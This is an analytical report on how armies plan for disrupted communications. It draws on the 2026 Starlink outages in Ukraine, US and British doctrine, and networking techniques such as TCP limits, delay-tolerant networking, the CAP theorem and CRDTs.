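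The outage lasted only two and a half hours, and Russian forces had no warning that would have let them plan an attack around it. Its reach is more worrying than its length. A jammer affects only receivers within its range, but this fault disconnected terminals along a front of about 1,100 kilometres at once, including those of neighbouring units that might otherwise have passed on each other's messages.

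### Russia loses Starlink, February 2026

By late 2025 Russian forces also depended on Starlink. SpaceX did not sell to them, so they bought terminals on the black market or through third countries. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that they used the terminals for almost all front-line coordination. Ukrainian troops tried to destroy the terminals one at a time, but a Ukrainian soldier says in *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* that this achieved little because the Russians replaced each one by the next morning.

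Ukraine pressed SpaceX to act after Russian crews began mounting its satellite terminals on attack drones. The satellite link let operators steer the drones in real time and made them hard to jam (The Insider, 2026). On 27 January a drone that Russia reportedly controlled this way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people. In early February SpaceX limited service in Ukraine to terminals on an official list. It also made terminals restart if they travelled faster than 90 km/h for two minutes, Freedman writes.

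According to *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, Russian units lost Starlink access on 5 February and relied mainly on older means of communication for several days. Freedman collects reports of paper maps, field telephones, couriers with memory sticks, and drones relaying radio signals. On 9 February an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. The worst of the gap may therefore have lasted only about four days, though OSW was unsure how far the replacements could match Starlink. Most Ukrainian users had registered their terminals in time and kept their service.

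Estimates of how much losing Starlink access harmed Russia come largely from Ukrainian officials and commanders. Freedman cites several, BBC's *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces* adds another, and Ground News' *Starlink Shutdown Hits Russia, Fuels Ukrainian Advances* (2026) summarises an analysis by the news agency AFP.

| Measure | Reported change after the cut-off | Origin of the figure |
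|---|---|---|
| Russian ground attacks, artillery and air strikes | Down 20–30% in the first week | Ukraine's General Staff |
| Clashes per day | 130–160, against 180–200 before | Reports that Freedman cites |
| Russian drone strikes | Down about 15% | A calculation that Freedman cites |
| Russian assaults in one sector east of Zaporizhzhia | Down for three to four days | Ukrainian commanders |
| Russia's "capacity for offence" | Down 50% | One person the BBC interviewed |
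| Land Ukraine retook, 11–15 February | 201 square kilometres | AFP, from battlefield data of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) |

The clash counts fit the General Staff's estimate, since the midpoints of the two ranges differ by about 24%. The 50% figure looks too high for these counts. The same adviser's claims that Russia's whole command system had collapsed fit them even less well.

The 201 square kilometres are the most striking entry and the hardest to attribute to the Starlink cutoff. Ukraine took this land after Russia had begun to deliver replacement terminals. *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast* (Wilk and Żochowski, 2026) notes that Ukraine had also sent additional forces, two brigades by some accounts. Russian troops held the area thinly. Kyiv Post's *Ukrainian Forces Press Local Counterattacks as Russian Assaults Slow After Starlink Cutoff* reports that ISW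 judged Ukraine was exploiting the communication failures but called the counterattacks tactical, not strategic.

Russian units on the rest of the front also lost Starlink, but OSW reported on 10 February that they had advanced south-east of Sloviansk and captured the town of Shakhove. Losing the link was evidently not enough to stop an attack. It probably helped Ukraine where Ukraine had fresh troops and Russia had few. Russian sources agreed that the cut-off had aided the counterattacks, and because they had good reason to deny it, their agreement is stronger evidence than Ukrainian statements to the same effect.

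Russian forces also faced their own government's restrictions on Telegram, a messaging app that many units used to coordinate. RBC-Ukraine reported that Russian military bloggers complained about the restrictions from 9 February. Freedman quotes one account in which a drone crew's sighting of a moving target reached operations officers within a minute through Telegram but could take several hours through the formal chain of command. The information was useless after 10 to 15 minutes. Ukraine's General Staff, however, thought the Telegram restrictions had little effect on the fighting. The two losses came only days apart, so the drop in Russian attacks is not enough to determine whether the Telegram restrictions mattered.

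Some of the reported effects are plausible but unconfirmed. Russian troops in the Zaporizhzhia sector reportedly destroyed one of their own assault groups, of 12 soldiers, because communications had broken down. The Kyiv Post reported that Russian ground robots that had carried food and ammunition forward also stopped working, so drivers had to make the same trips within reach of Ukrainian drones.

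### Speed limits on Ukraine's drones, October to December 2026

Ukraine's drones had been exempt from the February speed limit because their terminals could use the protocols of Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On 14 October 2026 the exemption failed, and drones began losing their connection above 160 km/h, though NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) shows that the threshold varied by location even that day. The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later. A Ukrainian corps near Huliaipole cancelled missions.

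The Starlink speed limits lasted more than a week. On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister said that connections were stable at speeds above 400 km/h (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). Commanders had reported lost drones and disrupted missions but published no totals.

Nobody has accepted responsibility. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House, and Meduza cites Western reports that say the same. President Trump denied making the decision, and the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved. Vice President Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX.

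In November Ukraine reported new speed limits, again at about 160 km/h. A Ukrainian official told Ravid (2026), in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again*, that the limits affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that 100% were failing by the third. SpaceX said there had been "no change", according to Katola (2026), in *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three*. The 100% figure cannot describe all drone flights for long. Four days later a Ukrainian soldier told Cook (2026), in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*, that the restrictions "can slow us down" and cause delays, which suggests that crews were still flying below the limit.

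Cook reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could travel at only half their previous speed, and that crews send them at targets up to 200 kilometres beyond the front. At 160 km/h, a 200-kilometre flight takes 75 minutes instead of about 38, so defenders have twice as long to shoot at them. Slower flight is a bigger problem for interceptor drones, which have to catch targets such as Russia's Geran-5 jet drones that can fly at up to 600 km/h. President Zelensky blamed the limits for successful Russian strikes on electrical substations.

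That claim does not fit easily with the accounts of two Ukrainian military sources in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). They described heavy losses of strike drones and cancelled missions, but one of them said the limits existed only over land Russia occupies. If so, they should not have affected an interceptor defending a substation well behind Ukrainian lines. Zelensky first said the disruption affected the whole front line as well as occupied areas, so the limits may have changed during the month, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

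Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026) reports that on 2 December US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Starshield was not yet operating in Ukraine because the contracts were unfinished, and that Starlink was working normally under a commercial contract. But Ukrainian officials had been saying for weeks that they had lost Starshield. The two sides may have been using the name for different things, since Ukraine's terminals seem to have been ordinary Starlink accounts with access to military features.

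The limits did much less harm to command on the ground, because Ukrainian forces use Starlink mostly for communications and data transfer, and a terminal beside a command post does not reach 160 km/h. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) credits working satellite links with part of the success of that summer offensive, which retook at least 277 square kilometres around Lyman. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the corps that led it, told Ukrainian media in October that the changes had affected military operations only briefly. Headquarters that lose a satellite link can also connect another radio or send a courier, while a drone deep in occupied territory has to carry its backup on board.

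## Why do armies plan for bad communications as the normal case?

The U.S. Army began to plan in earnest for bad communications in 2017, more than four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For about two decades before that, it built its command systems around links that no enemy had seriously attacked.

### Network-centric warfare

In 1998 the American admiral Arthur Cebrowski and the analyst John Garstka popularised the term network-centric warfare. They argued that a force should link its sensors, commanders and weapons so that everyone works from the same picture and can act faster than an enemy without such links. The 2003 invasion of Iraq seemed to support their argument. Baghdad fell in three weeks, and the American commander, Tommy Franks, said seeing the network at work was like having "died and gone to heaven", as Pence recalls in *Fighting as Intended* (2021).

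Pence, an army colonel who taught at the Command and General Staff College, thinks this success misled a generation of officers. No enemy in Iraq or Afghanistan could contest American use of radio or satellites, so leaders came to expect near-perfect awareness of the battlefield. The army kept extending the network to lower levels. According to the *2016 Portfolio Book* (2016) of PEO C3T, the office that bought the army's tactical networks, more than 75 units received new equipment that fiscal year. Some brigades got mobile connections from the command post down to soldiers on foot.

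The army knew that field links could be poor. The 2009 Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing listed poor links for headquarters in vehicles as one of several gaps in commanding on the move. By the late 2010s, the army expected an enemy to disrupt links deliberately and at every level.

### The halt to WIN-T

The U.S. Army's April 2017 manual on cyberspace and electronic warfare, *FM 3-12*, said the army had dominated the electromagnetic spectrum in Iraq and Afghanistan because its enemies lacked the technology to challenge it. The manual warned that regional powers now threatened that dominance. Much of the evidence for this threat came from the Donbas. Ben Hodges, who had commanded the army's forces in Europe, later said of Russian electronic warfare, "that's something we never had to worry about in Afghanistan and Iraq".

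That September, army leaders told a House subcommittee that they would stop buying the second version of WIN-T (Warfighter Information Network-Tactical). WIN-T linked command posts by satellite and line-of-sight radio, and the second version extended those links to moving vehicles. The leaders said the army's network was too complex and fragile, not mobile enough, and unlikely to survive against an opponent as capable as Russia. Units kept the equipment they already had while the army repaired what it could and looked for a replacement.

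Survivability was one reason, and another was that soldiers had found WIN-T hard to use. The judgement about survivability was a forecast, because no opponent able to jam WIN-T had ever fought a unit that relied on it. The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast look sound.

In October 2017 the army published a new edition of FM 3-0, its main manual on operations. The foreword warns that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were fielding the means to deny the United States its "long-held" freedom of action, including in space and cyberspace (quoted in Defense News, 2017). *Revised doctrine prepares Soldiers for changing global threats* (Lacdan, 2017) quotes a plainer warning that such opponents can "interrupt your networks".

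### What the army's current texts require

The army replaced that edition of FM 3-0 in October 2022 and again in March 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) still cited the March 2025 edition as current that December. The 2025 edition is organized around multidomain operations, which means combining forces on land and sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. According to the Modern War Institute's summary, the 2022 edition describes constant contact with the enemy in every domain and no safe rear area. Yet the 2022 edition also says, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that army units continuously benefit from satellite communications and other services "that they do not control". The doctrine therefore warns about communications links on which the army depends heavily.

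Matt Farmer, an analyst in the army's doctrine directorate, said at a conference that he expected a degraded communications environment "now and in the next five to seven years", according to C4ISRNET's *Military must train to fight when communications break down*.

The U.S. Army's network plans also shifted toward planning for DDIL. The *2021 Army Unified Network Plan* was mainly about merging separate networks under common standards, and the army reports that it consolidated 11 of 13 organizational networks in the first phase. Version 2.0, from March 2025, requires a network that can adapt quickly and get data to wherever units need it, even under DDIL. The most concrete task, for 2024 to 2026, is to modernise "hybrid" computing, which splits work between distant data centres and local machines, for tactical units under DDIL. The plan doesn't specify how long a unit should be able to work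 alone, or how little bandwidth it should be able to work with.

The army wrote its requirements for NGC2 in an unusual format, a short document called the Characteristics of Need that describes the problem and leaves the solution to companies. General Randy George, then the army's chief of staff, approved the first version in May 2024. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that its requirements included resilience against jamming and cyberattack and many alternative ways of moving data. Joe Welch, one of the officials behind the document, told Federal News Network that the army had started from "we just need to be able to communicate" and now wanted a design that accounted for the threat.

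The second version, from December 2024, drew on a field experiment held under DDIL conditions that September. According to DefenseScoop's *Army's next-gen command and control program will be a 'clean slate'*, its main addition was a diagram of the layers that have to work together, from applications down to radios. A third version followed in July 2025, and the chief of staff approved it as the programme's base requirement. DefenseScoop's *Army turning attention to AI for decision dominance* reports that this version focused on using AI to make sense of data faster than an enemy can.

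The U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) Capability Characteristics* (2025) notice lets only certified companies download the full document, so the public has to judge the DDIL requirement from shorter statements. AFCEA reports that the programme office wants a data platform that works in a "disrupted, disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth tactical environment". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, adds in *Army Modernization* (2026) that NGC2's computing layer must give access to applications and data with or without the cloud.

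### British and NATO thinking

The fullest British argument for designing around disruption comes from a think tank, not the British Army. Jack Watling's 2023 RUSI paper, *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, concludes that any future command system must "degrade gracefully and in a predictable manner" under constant disruption of the radio spectrum. It argues that troops should expect continual interruptions and treat the network as an advantage when they have it, without depending on it.

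Watling rejects the idea of one network for everything and proposes three:

- Front-line units would share positions and sightings directly with their neighbours over a radio mesh with low bandwidth.
- Weapons and the sensors that guide them would use whatever fast link is available, with strict priorities for who sends first.
- Headquarters would exchange orders and reports through a "combat cloud" reached by satellite, where delay matters less.

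If a jammer cuts the satellite links, the corps stops receiving reports for a while, but a platoon can still see the platoon next to it. The loss is predictable in the sense that a commander can plan for it.

Watling proposes that a force transmit all the time, in ways that leave an enemy unsure what each signal is, whereas much American advice on emission control is to transmit as little as possible. Units would also fight for connectivity, for example by attacking the enemy's sensors and weapons, rather than just work down a PACE plan as each link fails.

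Official British ambitions focus more on the benefits of being connected. The British Army Review (2024) reports that in July 2024 General Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, set a goal of doubling and then tripling the Army's lethality by the end of the decade, with data from all domains central to the effort.

NATO researchers were studying slow and unreliable field networks, which they call "disadvantaged grids", well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025), which discusses NATO force design after the invasion, starts from the fact that every soldier now carries electronic equipment. This equipment makes units faster and better coordinated, but it also means that an army's skill in using the electromagnetic spectrum and denying it to the enemy helps decide who wins.

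Even without jamming, allied armies have reason to plan for poor links because their systems are often incompatible. Pence points out that few of America's allies own systems that can communicate with its most advanced ones, and that the gap grows each time the United States issues better equipment. A brigade with excellent radios may still be able to exchange only voice or simple text with the allied brigade beside it.

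### Do opponents have the means and the motive?

The case for treating DDIL as the normal condition rests on three claims. The first is that opponents are able and willing to attack an army's links. The second is that a system built for good links fails abruptly when it loses them. The third is that an army loses little by planning for poor links, because a system built for them also works when links are good.

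Enemies have a clear motive to disrupt an army's communications. The more a force depends on something, the more its enemy gains by attacking it, and the US Army depends on space more than any other US service does. In 2005 the Russian theorists Makhmut Gareev and Vladimir Slipchenko wrote that Russia had to prepare for wars in which the United States strikes from a distance. Russia then invested heavily in electronic and cyber warfare, and its jamming in Ukraine leaves little doubt that it can disrupt an enemy's communications.

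China's military writings are at least as explicit. *The Science of Military Strategy* (2013), published by the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, states that the side with the upper hand in network warfare can "cause dysfunction in the adversary's command system". A 2015 study by the American research institute RAND said Chinese cyber warfare aims to control the flow of information to the enemy. A 2018 RAND study by Jeffrey Engstrom found that Chinese theorists see war as a contest between whole systems. They believe a force wins by paralysing the other side's system, and that cutting its flow of information is one of the main ways to do so.

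These texts are strong evidence of China's intentions but weak evidence of its capabilities. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979. China also keeps reorganizing its space, cyber and electronic warfare units. It put them under a single command in 2015 and broke that command up in 2024.

Attacking links also has drawbacks for the attacker, which affect how often an army should expect such attacks. China's 2007 anti-satellite test left debris that endangers every country's satellites, and about 3,000 pieces remained more than a decade later. Some satellites also warn of missile launches, so destroying one could escalate a war. Jamming is cheaper and easier to reverse, and Pence considers it much more likely. But an enemy may also leave a link alone to locate the people using it. Cyber weapons are usually exposed the first time they are used, which gives an attacker a reason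 to save them.

Pence goes further and expects whole zones in which no electronic communication is reliable. That would be more extreme than Ukraine, where both armies still fly thousands of drones. Pence also sees a "moderate" chance that a nuclear power would explode a nuclear weapon high above a remote area to burn out electronics. This seems too high, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and such a blast could damage the attacker's own satellites. The evidence supports planning for frequent, uneven disruption more than for total blackout.

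### Do systems built for good links fail abruptly?

Software often fails even when each connection is fairly reliable, because one task can depend on many connections. Suppose a headquarters needs ten online services to approve a strike. If each is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are available about 90% of the time. If each is available 90% of the time, the figure drops to 35%, and at 70% it is only 3%. If all ten services instead depend on one shared satellite link that works 90% of the time, the headquarters can approve strikes 90% of the time, but it loses all ten services whenever the link fails.

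Procedures can fail in the same way. At the conference C4ISRNET covered, Andrew Metrick, then at the Center for a New American Security think tank, said a unit's way of fighting collapses if it has to call a command post for permission to fire. Even a staff with up-to-date paper maps needs time to change how it tracks units, sends orders and requests artillery, and an enemy can attack in the meantime.

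Armies now want to spread a headquarters over several sites so that one missile strike can't destroy it, but this can make the problem of bad communications worse. As Watling points out, a staff in one place can connect its computers by cable or, if that fails, walk across and talk. A dispersed staff depends entirely on its network, even for its internal work.

An application or an approval process can stop abruptly when communications fail, but an army as a whole is more likely to slow down than to stop. When Russian units lost Starlink in February 2026, they returned to field telephones and couriers within days, and some kept advancing.

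### What does it cost to build for poor links?

The weakest of the three claims is that a system built for poor links still works on good ones. A program that sends short text reports does run as well on a fast link as on a slow one, but a force that sends only short text loses the benefits of fast links.

Watling describes two advantages of being able to see where all friendly units are. Soldiers don't have to stop and check whether movement ahead is hostile before they shoot, and commanders can drop the fixed boundaries between units, which an enemy would otherwise exploit as weak points. An army that forgoes these advantages for fear of jamming is worse off whenever its communications are not jammed.

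Sending less data also requires someone to choose what to send. Units can agree on priorities in advance, but then they may discard a detail that nobody expected to need. Analysts at a higher headquarters could choose better, but they would first need more data than front-line units can send.

Working around bad communications also uses power. Local computers replace some of the traffic to distant data centres, but they drain batteries that soldiers or vehicles have to carry. Rerouting traffic can drain batteries too. If a division's traffic regularly passes through a platoon's radios because the direct link is down, the platoon's batteries may run out, and both units lose the connection.

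NGC2 is expensive, but nobody knows how much of its cost is due to DDIL. GAO counted about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in the army's fiscal year 2026 request. Of that, $1.7 billion was for moving data and $1.2 billion was for computing hardware and infrastructure, the two layers that would include backup links and local computers. Any modern network would need much of this equipment even without DDIL. The army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but as of May 2026 it had not estimated NGC2's lifetime cost.

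A simple calculation shows when the trade-off is worthwhile. The scores below are invented and represent how well a force fights with each kind of system.

| System | Score with good links | Score with bad links | Beats the fully connected system if links are bad more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 10 | n/a |
| Always sends the minimum | 80 | 50 | 33% of the time |
| Sends more when links allow | 95 | 50 | 11% of the time |

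With these numbers, a system that always sends the minimum is worth having only if links are bad at least a third of the time. A system that adapts to the link is worth having even if links are bad much less often. How often links are bad also doesn't show how much the outages matter, because an enemy can save its jamming for the hour of an attack, and losing the network for that hour may matter more than having it for the rest of the week. So the claim holds for systems that adapt, but not for an army that simply gives up bandwidth.

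Pence would limit the cost by preparing only part of the force for the worst case. Some units would use field telephones, motorcycle couriers and human scouts instead of satellites and vulnerable networks. They would go in first and destroy the systems causing the blackout, and fully connected units would follow. The plan assumes that commanders know in advance where the blackout will be. It would also require new formations, since American divisions and corps had no reconnaissance units of this kind when Pence wrote.

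### Is "contested" too vague to design for?

An engineer designing a radio for a "contested environment" needs to know which links the enemy will attack, from where and for how long. Gaines and Suh, the signal officers who criticised all-or-nothing exercises, similarly argue in their Modern War Institute article that staffs should describe enemy jammers as precisely as they describe enemy tanks, by type, number and position. A staff could then judge whether using a particular radio now would reveal it to the enemy and make it useless later.

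Army officials are vague partly on purpose. Major General Patrick Ellis, who led the army's work on NGC2 requirements, argued in Federal News Network's *Army lays out high level concepts for next-gen C2* that a detailed document written today could be out of date in a year. That is a good reason not to specify a particular radio, but it doesn't justify leaving the conditions open. The army could require, for example, that a battalion that has lost its satellite link for 12 hours, and has only a 16 kbit/s radio, still delivers calls for fire within ten seconds and keeps its data on friendly positions less than two minutes old. Companies could choose how to meet that standard, and testers could check whether they had. The army could set such conditions in the more detailed NGC2 requirements that, according to GAO, it is still writing for particular types of unit.

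### Could large satellite constellations solve the problem?

Starlink held up against Russian jamming for years, and its thousands of satellites are much harder to destroy than the handful armies used to depend on. Its global outage in July 2025 lasted only 0.03% of the year. If so little downtime were typical, planning for bad links as the normal case would look excessive for any headquarters with a Starlink terminal.

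But Russian units lost the same service in a day because the company changed who could use it, and Ukrainian drones later lost part of it for reasons that nobody has fully explained. Adding satellites does not protect against a decision by the operator or a fault in its software. Ukraine has also tested these constellations only against Russia, and China may be able to disrupt them more. A satellite terminal is also little help to a soldier under trees with a handheld radio. Constellations will probably give headquarters better links most of the time, but armies still need to be able to work without them.

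### Why do armies still buy cloud and satellite services?

The U.S. Army's purchases suggest more confidence in its communications links than its doctrine does. The 2025 network plan makes one cyber command the sole provider of IT services and relies on commercial cloud computing. An army notice to companies about NGC2 promises "seamless cloud to edge access". Colonel Michael Kaloostian, who later led the army's work on NGC2 requirements, told DefenseScoop that NGC2 would send far more data to front-line units than current systems do.

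Centralising services makes sense because it avoids duplicate purchases and moves complicated work away from the soldiers closest to the enemy. The cloud can also be used under DDIL conditions for tasks that can wait. A division can draft next week's supply plan in a distant data centre and lose little if the link drops for an hour, but it should not depend on that data centre to approve a call for fire.

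Security checks are a harder case because the 2025 plan also adopts "zero trust", under which the network verifies every user and device instead of trusting anyone already inside. If the computer that does the checking is in a distant data centre, a unit that loses its link could lock out its own soldiers unless it can run the checks locally. The army therefore has to test whether NGC2 can work without its cloud. After a trial in early 2026, its evaluators planned to focus future tests on how the system's data layer and cloud work together under simulated DDIL.

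## How do networks and command posts keep working when links fail?

Most internet software is designed for good links, so an army that expects bad ones needs software that can cope with them. Email, file transfers and many web pages rely on TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which failed over the slow tactical radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested. TCP also performs badly on fast links that lose some traffic, such as a satellite link under light jamming.

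### Why TCP slows down

TCP splits a file into packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. The congestion window is the limit on how many unacknowledged packets the sender keeps in transit. While every packet arrives, the window grows by one packet per round trip, the time a packet takes to go out and its acknowledgement to come back. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves the window.

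TCP responds to lost packets by sending less. This works well on a wired network, where packets mostly disappear because a router has more traffic than it can hold. On a radio link, a packet may disappear because of jamming or because a hill blocks the signal, and sending less fixes neither problem. Galliera, Zaccarini and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Sail Dynamic Networks*, describe this as a basic weakness of TCP, including its widely used CUBIC version, in tactical networks.

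Mathis, Semke and colleagues, in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, worked out the speed limit that results. Suppose one packet in every 1/p goes missing, where p is the loss rate. The window climbs from W/2 packets to W, halves and starts again. Each climb takes W/2 round trips at an average of 3W/4 packets, so it delivers 3W²/8 packets. That number must equal 1/p, which gives W = √(8/(3p)). Dividing the data delivered by the time taken gives:

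rate ≈ (segment size / round-trip time) × 1.22 / √p

The segment size is the amount of data in each packet, and 1.22 is the square root of 3/2. The formula does not include the speed of the link. With 1,460-byte segments, a round trip of 600 milliseconds (typical of a satellite in high orbit) and 5% loss, the limit is about 106 kbit/s. An 8 Mbit/s satellite link could send a 10-megabyte image in ten seconds, but a single TCP connection would need more than 12 minutes. Cutting the round trip to 50 milliseconds, which is possible with a satellite in low orbit, raises the limit to about 1.3 Mbit/s.

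Real connections are slower than this. Many receivers acknowledge only every second packet, which lowers the formula's constant from 1.22 to 0.87 and the limit to about 76 kbit/s. GÉANT's *TCP Limitation Models* recommends the simple formula only for loss below 1%. At 5% loss, the average window is five to six packets, so two or three losses close together can leave the sender with too few acknowledgements to continue until a timer runs out.

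Some tactical software replaces TCP. Galliera and colleagues describe one such program, Mockets, which is designed to keep the link full despite losses. However, it shares the link poorly with other traffic and adapts slowly when capacity changes. In their test network, traffic moves from a 1 Mbit/s satellite link to a 256 kbit/s radio. Half a second's worth of data sent at the satellite speed takes about two seconds to cross the radio link, and urgent messages have to wait behind it. They propose a learned system that adjusts the window, which is the amount of data that can be in transit before it is acknowledged.

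A sender can also use error correction, adding one repair packet to every four data packets so that the receiver can recover any one lost packet without a resend. This uses a fifth of the link's capacity even when nothing is lost, and it fails when losses come in long runs.

### Delivering a message without a complete path

All of these methods need a working path from sender to receiver. Suppose a platoon can reach a supply truck from 10:00 to 10:05, and the truck can reach the battalion from 10:20. The platoon never has a complete path to the battalion, so every attempt to open an internet connection between them fails. With delay-tolerant networking, the truck's computer stores the platoon's message and passes it on to the battalion at 10:20.

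The main standard for this is the Bundle Protocol, which engineers developed largely for spacecraft. It wraps each message in a "bundle" with a destination, a creation time and a lifetime. Computers along the way delete the bundle when its lifetime ends. *An Open-Source Framework to Emulate Delay and Disruption Tolerant Networks* (Grover, 2026) describes a version built for communicating with the International Space Station. This version splits large bundles into fragments that can fit into short contacts, and it sends urgent bundles first. It also has custody transfer, in which the next computer acknowledges that it has taken responsibility for a bundle. With custody transfer, the platoon in the example could delete its copy at 10:05 without waiting to hear from the battalion.

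Carrying messages by truck delays them. A request for fuel is still useful after 20 minutes, but a call for fire on a moving tank is not, so the two need different lifetimes. The truck may also break down, or the enemy may capture it. Giving copies to several vehicles makes it less likely that a breakdown will stop a message, but it uses more capacity and makes capture of a copy more likely.

There is still little evidence that delay-tolerant networking would work for an army. *Selected Results from the REDMARS2 Project* (Feldmann, Nöthlich and colleagues, 2025) reports successful field tests with the European Space Agency, and its scenario included drones and satellite relays. But *DTN-COMET* (2025) describes the protocols' behaviour across different network conditions as relatively unexplored. Sofia and colleagues want pilot projects on jamming-resistant connectivity in 2026 and 2027, because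 civilian success is weak evidence of performance against an enemy.

### Using several paths

A mesh radio forwards other radios' messages, so a platoon behind a ridge can reach headquarters through a vehicle on top of the ridge. According to GAO, the army planned to use up to 23 types of hardware in NGC2, including mesh radios for vehicles and for soldiers on foot. An earlier package of equipment, C2 Fix, added antennas that hang from tethered drones to carry signals over obstacles.

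Forwarding messages takes airtime. If all the radios share one channel and are within range of each other, a message that crosses three hops occupies the channel three times, which cuts the useful capacity to about a third. Each relay transmission is also another signal for an enemy to find.

Using different kinds of link protects against more causes of failure than duplicating one kind. If a satellite link and a ground radio each work 70% of the time, independently, at least one of them works 91% of the time. A third such link raises this to 97%. Two terminals on the same satellite service would fall well short of this because one fault can disconnect both, as Ukrainian units found when a software fault disconnected every Starlink terminal at once. General Ellis, who now commands the 4th Infantry Division, calls the goal "transport diversity" in the U.S. Army's press briefing transcript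 *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025).

When a network has several links, a person or software has to choose among them. *Software-defined networking provides configurable C2 for Army's next generation data needs* (Eimers, 2025) describes networks in which software directs traffic, ranks data and adapts as conditions change. If a satellite link failed, for example, the software could move position reports to a slow radio and hold imagery until the link returned. Soldiers have less to configure, but the network becomes harder to understand. Chan and colleagues cite a warning that adjusting many parts of a network at once can create routing loops, in which messages circulate without arriving.

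The fastest link may also be the easiest to detect. Ellis, like Gaines and Suh, would let commanders weigh speed against the risk of detection, so the software needs the commander's emission limits as well as each link's speed.

Chan and colleagues think the network should ideally adapt so well that users never notice. That is right for a brief interruption, but a staff that does not notice it is down to its last link will not prepare to lose it. So users' screens should at least show how many paths remain.

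### Sending less, in a better order

On a 16 kbit/s radio, a 100-byte call for fire queued directly behind a 10-megabyte image waits 83 minutes. With a priority queue, it waits only for the radio to finish sending the current packet, which takes about 0.7 seconds for a 1,460-byte packet.

A priority queue sends urgent messages first, so a lower-priority image arrives later, or never if urgent traffic keeps coming. The queue is also useless if every staff section marks its own messages urgent, so units have to agree on the ranking beforehand and stick to it.

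A unit can also send the meaning of a message instead of the raw data, an approach known as semantic communication. Ten seconds of speech take up 20,000 bytes on a 16 kbit/s voice channel, while the same words as text take up about 150. Chan and colleagues mention a NATO group that is exploring automatic conversion of speech to text. Replacing an image with a text report reduces the data even more. A five-megabyte photograph of a tank is 50,000 times the size of a 100-byte report giving the type of vehicle, its position and the time.

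When software in the field sends a report of what it detected instead of the photograph, headquarters cannot check the original. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, headquarters sees a tank symbol and has no reason to doubt it. A reasonable compromise is to send the report first and keep the photograph, so that an officer can ask for a small cropped version before approving a strike.

### Why two units can never be certain they agree

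Acknowledgements can be lost just as messages can. Computer scientists illustrate this with the two generals problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy-held valley. They will win only if they attack together, and any messenger between them may be captured. The first sends "attack at dawn" but can't be sure that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived either. A confirmation of the confirmation could also be lost.

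No number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. Suppose some exchange could, and take the shortest one. Its last message might not arrive, and the sender, who cannot tell whether it did, attacks either way. The receiver must therefore attack even without that message. A shorter exchange that leaves it out would then also work, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

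When links are unreliable, armies have to accept some risk that orders will not arrive. Sending several copies of an order makes it more likely, but never certain, that one gets through. A commander can also set a default while communications are good, such as attacking at 05:00 unless ordered not to. The attack then needs no confirmation that morning, but the commander cannot be sure of stopping it because the cancellation might not arrive.

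### One record, two headquarters

The common operating picture raises a similar problem because several headquarters hold copies of it and each can change its own. A headquarters can check with the others before making a change while the network works, but not during a partition.

When failed links split a network into parts that cannot communicate, a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability. Consistency means that every computer gives the latest version of a record, and availability means that every working computer answers every request. A headquarters cut off from others must either refuse some requests or risk disagreeing with them. The American computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed this limit in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. It is called the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance, which is the ability to keep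 working during such a split.

One way to keep a shared database consistent is to allow changes only when a majority of its copies can communicate. If five headquarters each hold a copy and a link failure separates three from two, the three can go on making changes while the two have to wait, so the copies never conflict. But forward units are the most likely to be cut off in a small group, and they probably have the most urgent changes to make.

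The alternative is to let each unit keep updating its own copy of the data and merge the copies later. Suppose brigades A and B share a record of an enemy rocket launcher, and the link between them fails at 10:00. At 10:05 A uses a drone to find the launcher at a new position and updates its copy. At 10:08 B fires at the old position, believes it has destroyed the launcher and marks it destroyed in its own copy. The link returns at 10:30.

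| Merging rule | Merged record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version of the whole record wins | Destroyed, at the old position | A's sighting disappears |
| The latest version of each field wins | Destroyed, at the new position | Neither brigade reported this |
| Keep both versions | Two versions, marked as a conflict | Somebody has to check |

B probably hit something else, since the launcher had left before B fired. Both timestamp rules discard this clue and leave a working launcher marked as destroyed. They also depend on accurate clocks. If A's clock were five minutes fast, its 10:05 update would be stamped 10:10 and would override B's.

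### Data types that merge themselves

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) stores data so that copies merge to the same result whatever order the updates arrive in. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) explains that copies can change independently while the network is split, and that any two that have received the same updates end up equivalent.

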